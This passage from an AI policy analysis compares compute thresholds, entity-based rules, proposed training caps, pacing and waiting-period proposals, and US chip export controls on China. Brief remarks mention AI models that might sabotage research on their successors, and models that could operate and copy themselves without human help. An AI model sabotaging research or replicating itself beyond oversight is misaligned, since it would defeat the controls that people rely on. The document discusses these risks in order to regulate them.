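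One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperformed Falcon 180B, released seven months earlier. The gap in training compute was smaller than the gap in parameters. Llama took about a fifth of Falcon's compute because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Even so, a compute threshold between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

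In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for regulators. They agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and should not determine which safeguards a model needs. A model above the threshold would trigger a notification and closer examination, such as capability tests, whose results would determine what happens next. Compute suits this first step because it correlates with capability, outsiders can verify it, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Capability tests give better information about danger, but they can't be run until there is a model to test.

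Hooker's examples are a weaker objection to a threshold used as a first filter than to one that treats every model above it as dangerous. A filter that wrongly includes Falcon 180B only makes its developer run some tests, but if it excludes Llama 3 8B and that model is dangerous, nobody may check it at all. Missing a dangerous model is usually the worse error, so a first filter should be set low. The duties it triggers should be light enough for harmless models to pass through quickly, and heavier duties can wait for test results.

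The EU's design comes closest to this, because a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model is safe, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below that threshold. SB 53 has neither option and leaves out every model below its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times higher.

Hooker recommends that governments replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust as new models appear, and combine compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, also want regulators to update them and add other measures. The two sides mainly disagree about whether compute is a reliable enough first step, and evidence since 2024 has weakened the case that it is. Compute estimates for the same generation of models differ tenfold, and so do those for GPT-5 and an open-weight rival with similar scores. This difference is as large as the gap between the EU and US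 thresholds.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. They point out that a modern AI system often combines several models with other software, and that its abilities depend on that software and on the computing power used to run the system, as well as on training. A rule that lists the features of dangerous models can therefore become outdated quickly, and they doubt that an agency with the power to revise it could easily do so.

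Regulators already supervise whole companies in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A law that covers the whole company applies whether a new capability comes from more pre-training, better reinforcement learning or an unreleased model that helps train others. The regulator can examine how the company makes decisions, protects its model weights and uses its models internally.

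Such a law still needs a way to decide which companies are large. Revenue is easy to check, because companies already report it for tax and accounting. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the FRONTIER Act, criticises an earlier federal draft for using revenue alone. Under that draft, a company with plenty of investment but no sales could have trained frontier models without any duties.

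The FRONTIER Act looks at spending too. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three levels, each of which includes all the duties below it:

| Level | Test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Safety framework, annual audit, registration |
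| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The revenue test covers 36 months and includes affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a business. A developer with no revenue would have to publish reports if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, but it would not reach the second level no matter how much it spent.

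Tests that apply to companies suit rules for the frontier because staying at the frontier now costs far more than any single training run. A test based on total spending would cover Anthropic even if all its models were small. But it would probably have exempted DeepSeek when it built V3, since developing that model probably cost less than $50 million in total. As costs fall, more companies like DeepSeek could reach today's dangerous capabilities while spending far less than a billion-dollar threshold.

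Company regulation can put the first developers to reach a capability under supervision. When much smaller companies can reproduce that capability, governments need a rule that depends on what a model can do or who has access to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose company regulation as the only rule for AI.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes rules that would apply to a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic notes that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that the law might later need a threshold based on capability.

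On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill. Anthropic confirmed that the bill was based on the framework, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft. The bill would override some state laws on frontier AI, so its threshold could replace California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations instead of applying alongside it.

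David Sacks objected the next day in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part. He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. On 30 November, EconoTimes reported, he added that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals.

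Sacks would be right about a law that used 10²⁵ FLOP as its only test, because many start-ups could afford a training run of that size. It costs about $14 million at Olmo 3 prices, and Scharre's figures imply about $3 million by 2029. But the framework also tests the company, so its rules would apply to such a start-up only if it had $500 million in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget. If the draft bill keeps those tests, it exempts nearly all the companies that Sacks says he wants to protect.

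The framework adjusts its $500 million revenue test for inflation, but AI revenue has grown much faster than prices. A software company could pass $500 million while still far behind the frontier. If it customised an open-weight model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the law counted the original developer's compute, the company could be covered after doing little training itself. Congress could prevent this by counting only the compute a company adds, or by raising the revenue test as the industry grows.

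McCandlish replied on 4 December that a threshold of 10²⁶ would fail to cover powerful models. Anthropic has an interest in this argument too. It already does much of the testing and reporting that it wants the law to require, so new duties would cost it less than they would cost a large rival that doesn't already do this work.

The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would still matter for the largest developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ FLOP has some company-wide duties, but it has to publish transparency reports only for models above the threshold. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not need one. A rival with equally good methods could avoid the law completely by keeping every training run just below 10²⁶, with little loss in its models' performance. Doing the same with a 10²⁵ threshold would be much harder today,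 though it will get easier as methods improve.

The lower threshold is therefore better for a federal law that keeps the company tests but worse for one that drops them. The lower threshold's main weakness, which the FRONTIER Act shares, would be that a capable developer with a small budget has no duties. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend one directly. A lower threshold brings more models under the law, but the protection this gives also depends on what officials can do when a test finds something dangerous.

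## How long can a cap on training compute hold?

No country has adopted a compute cap, which would forbid training a model with more than a set number of FLOP. The main proposals come from people who want an international agreement to keep developers from building AI that nobody can control. The highest proposed cap is a thousand times the lowest.

Aaron Scher, who wrote MIRI's 60-fold estimate of progress in training methods, drafted such an agreement with colleagues in 2025. Their draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under official oversight. Also in 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues proposed 10²⁷, as did Anthony Aguirre.

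### What the proposed caps would have allowed

The table applies the three levels to some well-known models. The figure for Llama 3 8B is calculated from the model's size and the amount of training data, and the figure for Olmo 3 covers only the main phase of training.

| Model | Training compute | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | allowed | allowed | allowed |
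| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

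A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped none of these models, except possibly Claude Mythos, which has a rough hardware-based estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The cap would therefore mainly affect future models.

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4 in 2022. Developers can now train much more capable models within that cap. Moonshot did so with Kimi K2.5, which scores about as well as GPT-5.

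Scher's cap of 10²⁴ would affect far more than the leading companies, since it would forbid Olmo 3, which a non-profit institute trained for less than $3 million. Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, builds on Scher's draft in *The Closing Window*, and his reasoning supports a wide safety margin like this one. He wants to prevent models that could cause a catastrophe, as well as models that could help build such a model or be modified into one. Prevention has to come before training, because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

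A cap on new training also leaves existing models in circulation. Someone could download Kimi K2.5 and train it further with much less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rules would have to count the original developer's compute toward the cap or set a separate limit for additional training.

### How quickly better methods erode a cap

The formula for the capability lag also gives the rate at which a cap has to fall to keep a dangerous capability out of reach. Every year, officials have to divide the cap by the annual gain from better methods. At a sixfold annual gain, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to 1.7 × 10²³ after one year, 2.8 × 10²² after two, and 10²² after 2.6 (ln 100 / ln 6). The table shows how long each proposed cap takes to reach 10²² FLOP under low, middle and high estimates of the annual gain.

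| Starting cap | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10.5 years | 6.4 years | 2.8 years |

Scher's draft requires oversight of training runs that use 10²² FLOP or more. Once the cap has fallen to that level, a developer could go directly from a run that officials do not monitor to one that is illegal. Higher caps take longer to fall that far, but only because they allow more capable models from the start.

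If officials instead leave the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, legal models keep improving. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, then after three years a run just below the cap would produce a model that takes about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, more than three times the compute used for GPT-5.

The faster estimates apply best to capabilities that existing models already have. For a capability that no model has yet, 60-fold a year is probably much too high. A cap should also slow research somewhat, because some methods can be shown to work only in large runs that the cap would prohibit. But developers could still use existing AI systems to do research. All the published estimates come from years when the largest runs were growing quickly, so none measures progress under a cap.

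### Smaller clusters and limits on research

As the compute needed for a capability falls, so does the number of chips needed. The following cluster sizes assume three months of training on H100s at 40% utilisation, with each chip performing about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time.

| Training run | H100s for a three-month run | Cost at Olmo 3 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | $1.4 billion |
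| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | $14 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | $1.4 million |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | $14,000 |

Only a very large data centre could carry out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Three H100s fit in a single server, and many universities and small companies have such a server. In Barnett's plan, every cluster above a certain size moves into a monitored data centre, and this threshold has to be low enough that no unmonitored cluster can carry out a forbidden run. Training spread over many sites would make the threshold harder to set, since no single site would need many chips.

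In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, making sure new chips go only to those data centres, and finding hidden chips. They expect finding hidden chips to become intractable first as the threshold falls. They expect the other two tasks to remain technically feasible, though more expensive, because inspectors can check chips individually and very few companies can make advanced ones. Finding hidden chips would be easier if governments tracked production from the start, because the hidden stock could not grow. The analysis leaves out legal and political obstacles, and covers only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards in home computers.

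Governments could also try to slow the progress that erodes the cap. If limits on research cut the annual gain from sixfold to threefold, a cap of 10²⁴ would take 4.2 years instead of 2.6 to reach 10²². With a twofold gain, it would take 6.6 years. Barnett thinks governments would need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. He would aim them at work that makes AI more capable in general, but does not settle their exact scope.

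That scope would be difficult to define. A method that makes training more efficient helps a developer of weather models as well as one building a general-purpose system, and researchers now routinely publish such methods. Enforcement would also be intrusive. One approach Barnett describes is to track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Some researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments might not let inspectors into classified programmes. Few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, though, so others might notice if a government secretly recruited many of them. But interviews would achieve little if AI systems could do the research themselves.

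### What could end the ability to restrain training

Governments that see no need for a cap today might want one later. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it more difficult or impossible by then. He rates five of them "almost impossible" to reverse:

- continued progress in algorithms
- a new approach to AI that needs far less training compute, or large gains from running models for longer
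- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model's weights
- the release of a model that can operate and copy itself without human help

A dangerous model is hard to get rid of even if its developer never releases it. Training creates many copies across many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A government could order the developer to delete every copy, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that none remains. Governments would therefore have to monitor how the developer uses its chips and, if the model leaked, every cluster that could run it.

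Barnett rates six more developments as difficult to reverse. For example, chips may spread to places governments do not know about, or society may come to depend on AI so heavily that restraint becomes unpopular. He considers the other four reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to allow inspections.

Barnett describes many of these developments as irreversible, a stronger claim than his own ratings support. Progress in algorithms, the item on the list that most directly weakens a cap, also has no obvious point at which it becomes too late to act. He accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution, so the case for his recommendations depends heavily on their downsides.

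Most of the proposed measures are fairly modest. Governments would locate existing AI chips and require new ones to report their location in order to work. They would discourage chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing from large data centres. Export controls on chip-making equipment would keep production in few places. Governments would also pay for research on ways to tell training from inference without seeing everything a customer does. Existing methods are prototypes, and they would have to withstand tampering by a state.

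Barnett also wants AI developers to report their models' capabilities, any safety incidents and the chips they hold, and he wants legal protection for whistleblowers. Governments could go further and place permanent inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their main AI data centres are.

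Much of this would be useful even if no government ever imposed a cap. Officials cannot enforce an ordinary reporting threshold well unless they know who has chips and what the chips are being used for. The location requirement is probably the hardest to justify without a cap, because it would affect every buyer of new AI chips and would have to be permanent. Barnett says a device that the owner can switch off cannot show that a chip is where it should be.

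### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

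The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause in the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and developers could not deploy any they had not yet released.

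The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The House bill raises the first criterion to AI that surpasses people in most fields. This definition does not go out of date as training gets cheaper. But like any capability test, it applies only after training, which Barnett argues may be too late.

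The pause has the opposite weakness, because an American company with methods as good as Moonshot's could stay below 10²⁵ FLOP and still train models close to GPT-5's level. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, the best model the company could legally train just before each yearly adjustment would have six times the effective compute of the best it could train just after the previous one. Lowering the limit would fix this but would stop more work by universities and small companies, whereas a reporting threshold set too low would only give them some paperwork.

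Both versions of the bill are still in committee. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has resisted calls for oversight much weaker than the bill's.

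### Slowing development without a fixed cap

Other proposals limit the computing power or AI help used in research. They do not require officials to know how much compute a dangerous model would take to train.

*How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), sets out four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies might have to use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for anything else, including private work on better models.

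Companies might pass off ordinary research as safety work, so they would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. Any advance in capability from that work would then help their competitors too. Officials would measure how capable the leading models were and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast.

Instead of using these percentages, the government could control which models companies use to automate AI research. The group suggests allowing only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Researchers would then have more time to study a model before it could influence its successors or sabotage the research.

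The last option is a direct limit on risk, which independent assessors would estimate. The group's example is a limit of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, or about 11% over a year. It considers this option the best in principle, because a company could proceed whenever it had good evidence of safety. But the estimates would be subjective, and an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

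*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of how a limit on research compute might work. In the example, a company uses 66% of its computing power for research that improves capabilities. The limit cuts this to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

The company would record the chip-hours, user and purpose of every job on its computers, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Any job that does would count as capabilities research, even if it also helped safety. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those not counted as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the report.

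Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define capabilities research precisely, but they think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities research could be using 26%.

Growth in computing power would also undermine a percentage limit. Lowering the research share from 66% to 20% cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3, but a company that quadruples its total compute each year would be back to the original amount in about ten months. With a 5% limit, it would take just under two years. Officials would therefore have to keep lowering the percentage, as they would a cap. Lowering the percentage on time would be easier, because companies know how fast their own computing power is growing, whereas nobody knows how fast training methods will improve.

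### A wait before models help build their successors

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed making developers wait before using a frontier AI model to train future ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, The National reports, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also sets out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside AI companies.

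Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait. It lasts 14 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei compares the legal version to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The comparison is reasonable, because the rule would have the most effect when development was fastest. With a 90-day wait, at most four generations of models a year could each help build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. If a new generation takes a year to build, even a 90-day wait changes little, especially since older models can continue the research during the wait. If AI cut that time to a month, a 90-day wait would prevent most of the acceleration. The rule does not limit how much each generation can improve on the last.

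This also explains why critics find it too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today, Common Dreams reports. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months, which would allow only one or two generations a year.

A waiting period remains effective for the companies it covers even as training gets cheaper. But if the law applies only to leading companies, smaller ones will eventually be able to build equally capable models without a waiting period.

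### The arguments over a halt

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

How much benefit people would lose depends on the type of restriction. Under Barnett's plan, people could go on using existing models, and some specialised training could continue. Training AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Scher's cap. Dean and Larsen's example gives customers more computing power than before. People would lose whatever more capable general-purpose models might have contributed, for example to medicine, and that could be a great deal. They might also lose existing models, because if states did not trust each other's monitoring, Barnett's last resort would be to switch the chips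 off and let inspectors from rival countries check that they were off.

An international agreement is the way to restrain rivals. Barnett agrees with Amodei that a country that stops on its own risks falling behind, and he wants global restraint, backed by inspections and, in extreme cases, the threat of military force. Lifland and colleagues would start with domestic rules, partly because Chinese developers would then have less American work to copy. Domestic rules are easier to start with, but they would not stop a rival that could make progress independently.

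Inspections would be unwelcome, particularly at military data centres. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties even though they deeply distrusted each other. Satellite images, power use and sales records could settle some cases without a visit. These methods suit large sites better than single servers, so the START precedent is most relevant while dangerous training still needs thousands of chips.

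Whether a pause is feasible depends partly on who has to agree. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make American companies slow down today with little preparation. A worldwide cap would need China's cooperation and years of inspections, which Barnett concedes leaders are unlikely to accept now. Amodei's judgement is most persuasive for a worldwide cap. The company he runs would lose heavily from a long pause, although it has already delayed training its next model.

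Some critics doubt that Amodei would support even his own proposals in Congress. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with much of the essay but notes that Anthropic's October draft, the only federal bill the company has promoted, contained none of the essay's stronger ideas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

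Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project reject approving models one at a time. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could make reckless development look safe. The same objection applies to the limit on risk that their colleagues consider ideal. A compute cap avoids judging each model separately, but officials would still need some idea of what models can do to set the cap and decide how far to lower it each year.

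## How much do chip export controls slow the countries they target?

Chip export controls aim to make training harder and more expensive for Chinese developers. Unlike a compute cap, which would hold back every developer, they leave American companies free to train what they like. How long the controls delay Chinese developers depends on how much more those developers pay for computing and how quickly better methods offset the extra cost.

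### A developer stuck with 2020 chips

Scharre models the controls by imagining a developer that can never use a chip newer than Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. For everyone else, the speed a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. After *n* years, the restricted developer's cost penalty is

cost penalty = 2^(*n*/2.1)

That gives nearly 4 in 2024, about 5 in 2025 and 10 in 2027. A frontier model that costs other developers $280 million in 2024 costs the restricted developer about $1 billion. One that costs others $1.5 billion in 2026 costs it more than $10 billion. (Some of Scharre's chart captions put the cut-off at 2022, but his numbers only fit 2020.)

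Few companies could pay such sums for long, so the restricted developer soon drops out of the race for the frontier. But it can still learn better methods. If it waits until they have cut the compute required to a tenth, it can train the same model on old chips for what the leader originally paid. At Scharre's rate, the compute required halves every 8.4 months, so a tenfold penalty costs

log₂ 10 × 8.4 months ≈ 28 months

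Scharre's delay of two to three years comes from the same formula as the capability lag, with the cost penalty in place of the compute shortfall. In his model, algorithms improve three times as fast as hardware, so the delay is a third of the time since the cut-off. After seven years without new chips, the developer is 28 months behind, and each further year adds four months.

The delay shrinks if methods improve faster than Scharre assumed.

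| Annual fall in compute needed | Delay in 2024 | Delay in 2025 | Delay in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold (Scharre) | 16 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| 6-fold | 9 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 4 months | 5 months | 7 months |

At the fastest rate, seven years of perfectly enforced controls would gain only seven months.

One of Scharre's examples understates the cost of late access under his own assumptions. In it, the restricted developer spends around $50 million by 2030 to match the $1.5 billion model of 2026. Better algorithms alone would reduce the cost to about $200 million. The remaining factor of four is almost exactly what four years of better chips would save, so the calculation seems to include hardware progress that his assumptions are supposed to exclude. This does not affect the delay of two to three years.

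### How realistic is the model?

Scharre presents his cost penalty as an upper bound because he assumes that the controls work perfectly. He knew in 2024 of reports that suppliers were smuggling chips into China. Chinese companies could also rent computing from cloud providers, which the controls did not then cover, or reorganise to hide who owned a buyer.

Scharre also assumes that China makes no progress in making its own chips. SMIC, a Chinese chip maker, was already making fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones, but struggled to produce them in large quantities. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together control 90% of the market for chip-making equipment and restrict what they sell to China. But the penalty depends on the best chips a developer can get from any source. If Chinese factories could match the price-performance of 2023's best chips by 2027, the penalty that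 year would be a little under 4 instead of 10, and the delay at Scharre's rates would fall to 16 months.

Scharre assumes that a restricted developer can buy as many old chips as it likes, which makes the controls look weaker than they would be. The United States has banned sales of the older A100 to China too. To finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months at 40% utilisation, a company needs about 32,000 H100s or 100,000 A100s, which are about a third as fast. Scharre reports that Chinese firms bought roughly 100,000 A800s and H800s, versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia modified for China, before the United States banned those as well. A single run could therefore take up much of that stock. The modified chips also exchange data with each other more slowly, which makes large runs less efficient, and longer runs delay results, so a developer can't solve all of these problems by spending more.

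The model gives a two-year delay for 2026, even for a developer with as much money as the leader. Chinese developers spend much less than the American leaders, yet Epoch AI estimates that they lag by seven months on average. Distillation and faster progress in methods explain part of the difference. Chinese developers also had much better chips than the model assumes. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and others have apparently used newer chips.

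### Four years of changing rules

The United States has changed its restrictions several times since October 2022, when it banned sales of the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules to cover both chips from 17 November 2023. According to The National Law Review (2026), BIS also barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. Lawyers are now arguing about what that phrase covered.

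Nvidia then designed the H20, an even slower chip, for Chinese customers. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed that July to license it.

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with an allowance for small buyers, and also covered some model weights. In May 2025, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the press release was also a rule, so the non-enforcement policy could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, having never enforced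 it.

The largest relaxation came in January 2026, when BIS began reviewing licence applications for H200-class chips case by case. The rule published in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States. Buyers also have to screen their customers so that barred companies cannot use the chips remotely.

The H200 has the same rating as the 2022 H100 under the export rules' measure of computing performance. A Chinese developer that could buy it freely would therefore be limited to 2022-level chips instead of 2020-level ones. In Scharre's model, that difference reduces the 2027 penalty from about tenfold to fivefold, and the delay from 28 months to 20. If better methods bring a sixfold gain each year, the delay falls from 15 months to 11. Scharre's projection assumes that US officials keep their limit fixed as chips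 improve, which he had reported they expected to do.

Companies allowed to apply for a licence have not always received chips. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without action. Because these chips were meant for Southeast Asia, the case is weak evidence of how many H200s have reached China itself.

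The more advanced Blackwell chips remain off limits to Chinese companies. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that this restriction applies wherever a Chinese company's data centre is located. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that an exporter needs a licence even if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates.

### How much computing power does China have?

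ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. Its April estimate, made before it built a new model of Chinese compute, was more than a third. For training frontier models, where large clusters matter, the share is still about a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

If the 1.2 million H100 equivalents that China rents are a third of its compute suited to frontier training, it has about 3.6 million of that kind. If they are also a fifth of all its compute, the total is about 6 million, somewhat more than Google alone owned at the end of 2025. On these figures, only about half of the compute that China does not rent is suited to frontier training. ChinaTalk notes that rented chips sit in much larger clusters than chips made in China, which helps explain why renting matters more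 than its share of the total suggests.

The unrented part includes chips that companies bought before the bans, bought under licence, smuggled or had made to Chinese designs. The evidence on smuggling is mostly about money. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under criminal investigation in the United States, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Neither that sum nor the existence of an investigation shows how many of the chips reached Chinese users.

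In the best-known accusation, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, posted on X on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip. He wrote that the company had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026).

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3. But the quoted passage about Thailand is qualified by the word "likely" and does not name K3. In November, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, went further. He told the Hindustan Times that Moonshot had trained K3 on the Thai servers, and attributed the claim to the White House. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment in July, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation, according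 to Stan (2026), in *White House*.

The wider claim has some independent support. ChinaTalk cites an analysis in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could have obtained these chips only by renting or smuggling them. If DePue is right, several of China's best models benefited from hardware that the controls were meant to deny, so the models' small lag does not show that Chinese labs manage well without it.

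Chinese developers have also said that a lack of chips limits them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Companies' attempted purchases are better evidence than interviews. The H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted would have roughly doubled China's rented compute. Tencent reportedly planned to lease 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle for five years, but Oracle cancelled the deal in early November after US officials raised concerns. Fedasiuk says the Chinese government, by contrast, maintains that its labs do not depend on foreign computing.

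### The November 2026 rule on renting

BIS announced its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, filed it the next day, and put it into effect on 19 November. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect before the end of the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

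The main provision requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre abroad gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. BIS adds up the access of all the restricted companies and treats data centres that share work over a network as one. The Diffusion Rule let a single buyer have more than twice as much each year without a licence.

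A supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking who rents the chips. Being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. The supplier must also obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for restricted companies. The rule also applies after delivery. If an operator in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats that change as a new transfer that requires a licence.

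BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centres that already serve such companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue to serve them without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will review each application individually but has not stated what it will consider. According to ChinaTalk, it expects about a hundred more applications a year.

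A second provision requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers buyers there too likely to pass chips on to China. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates now has a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

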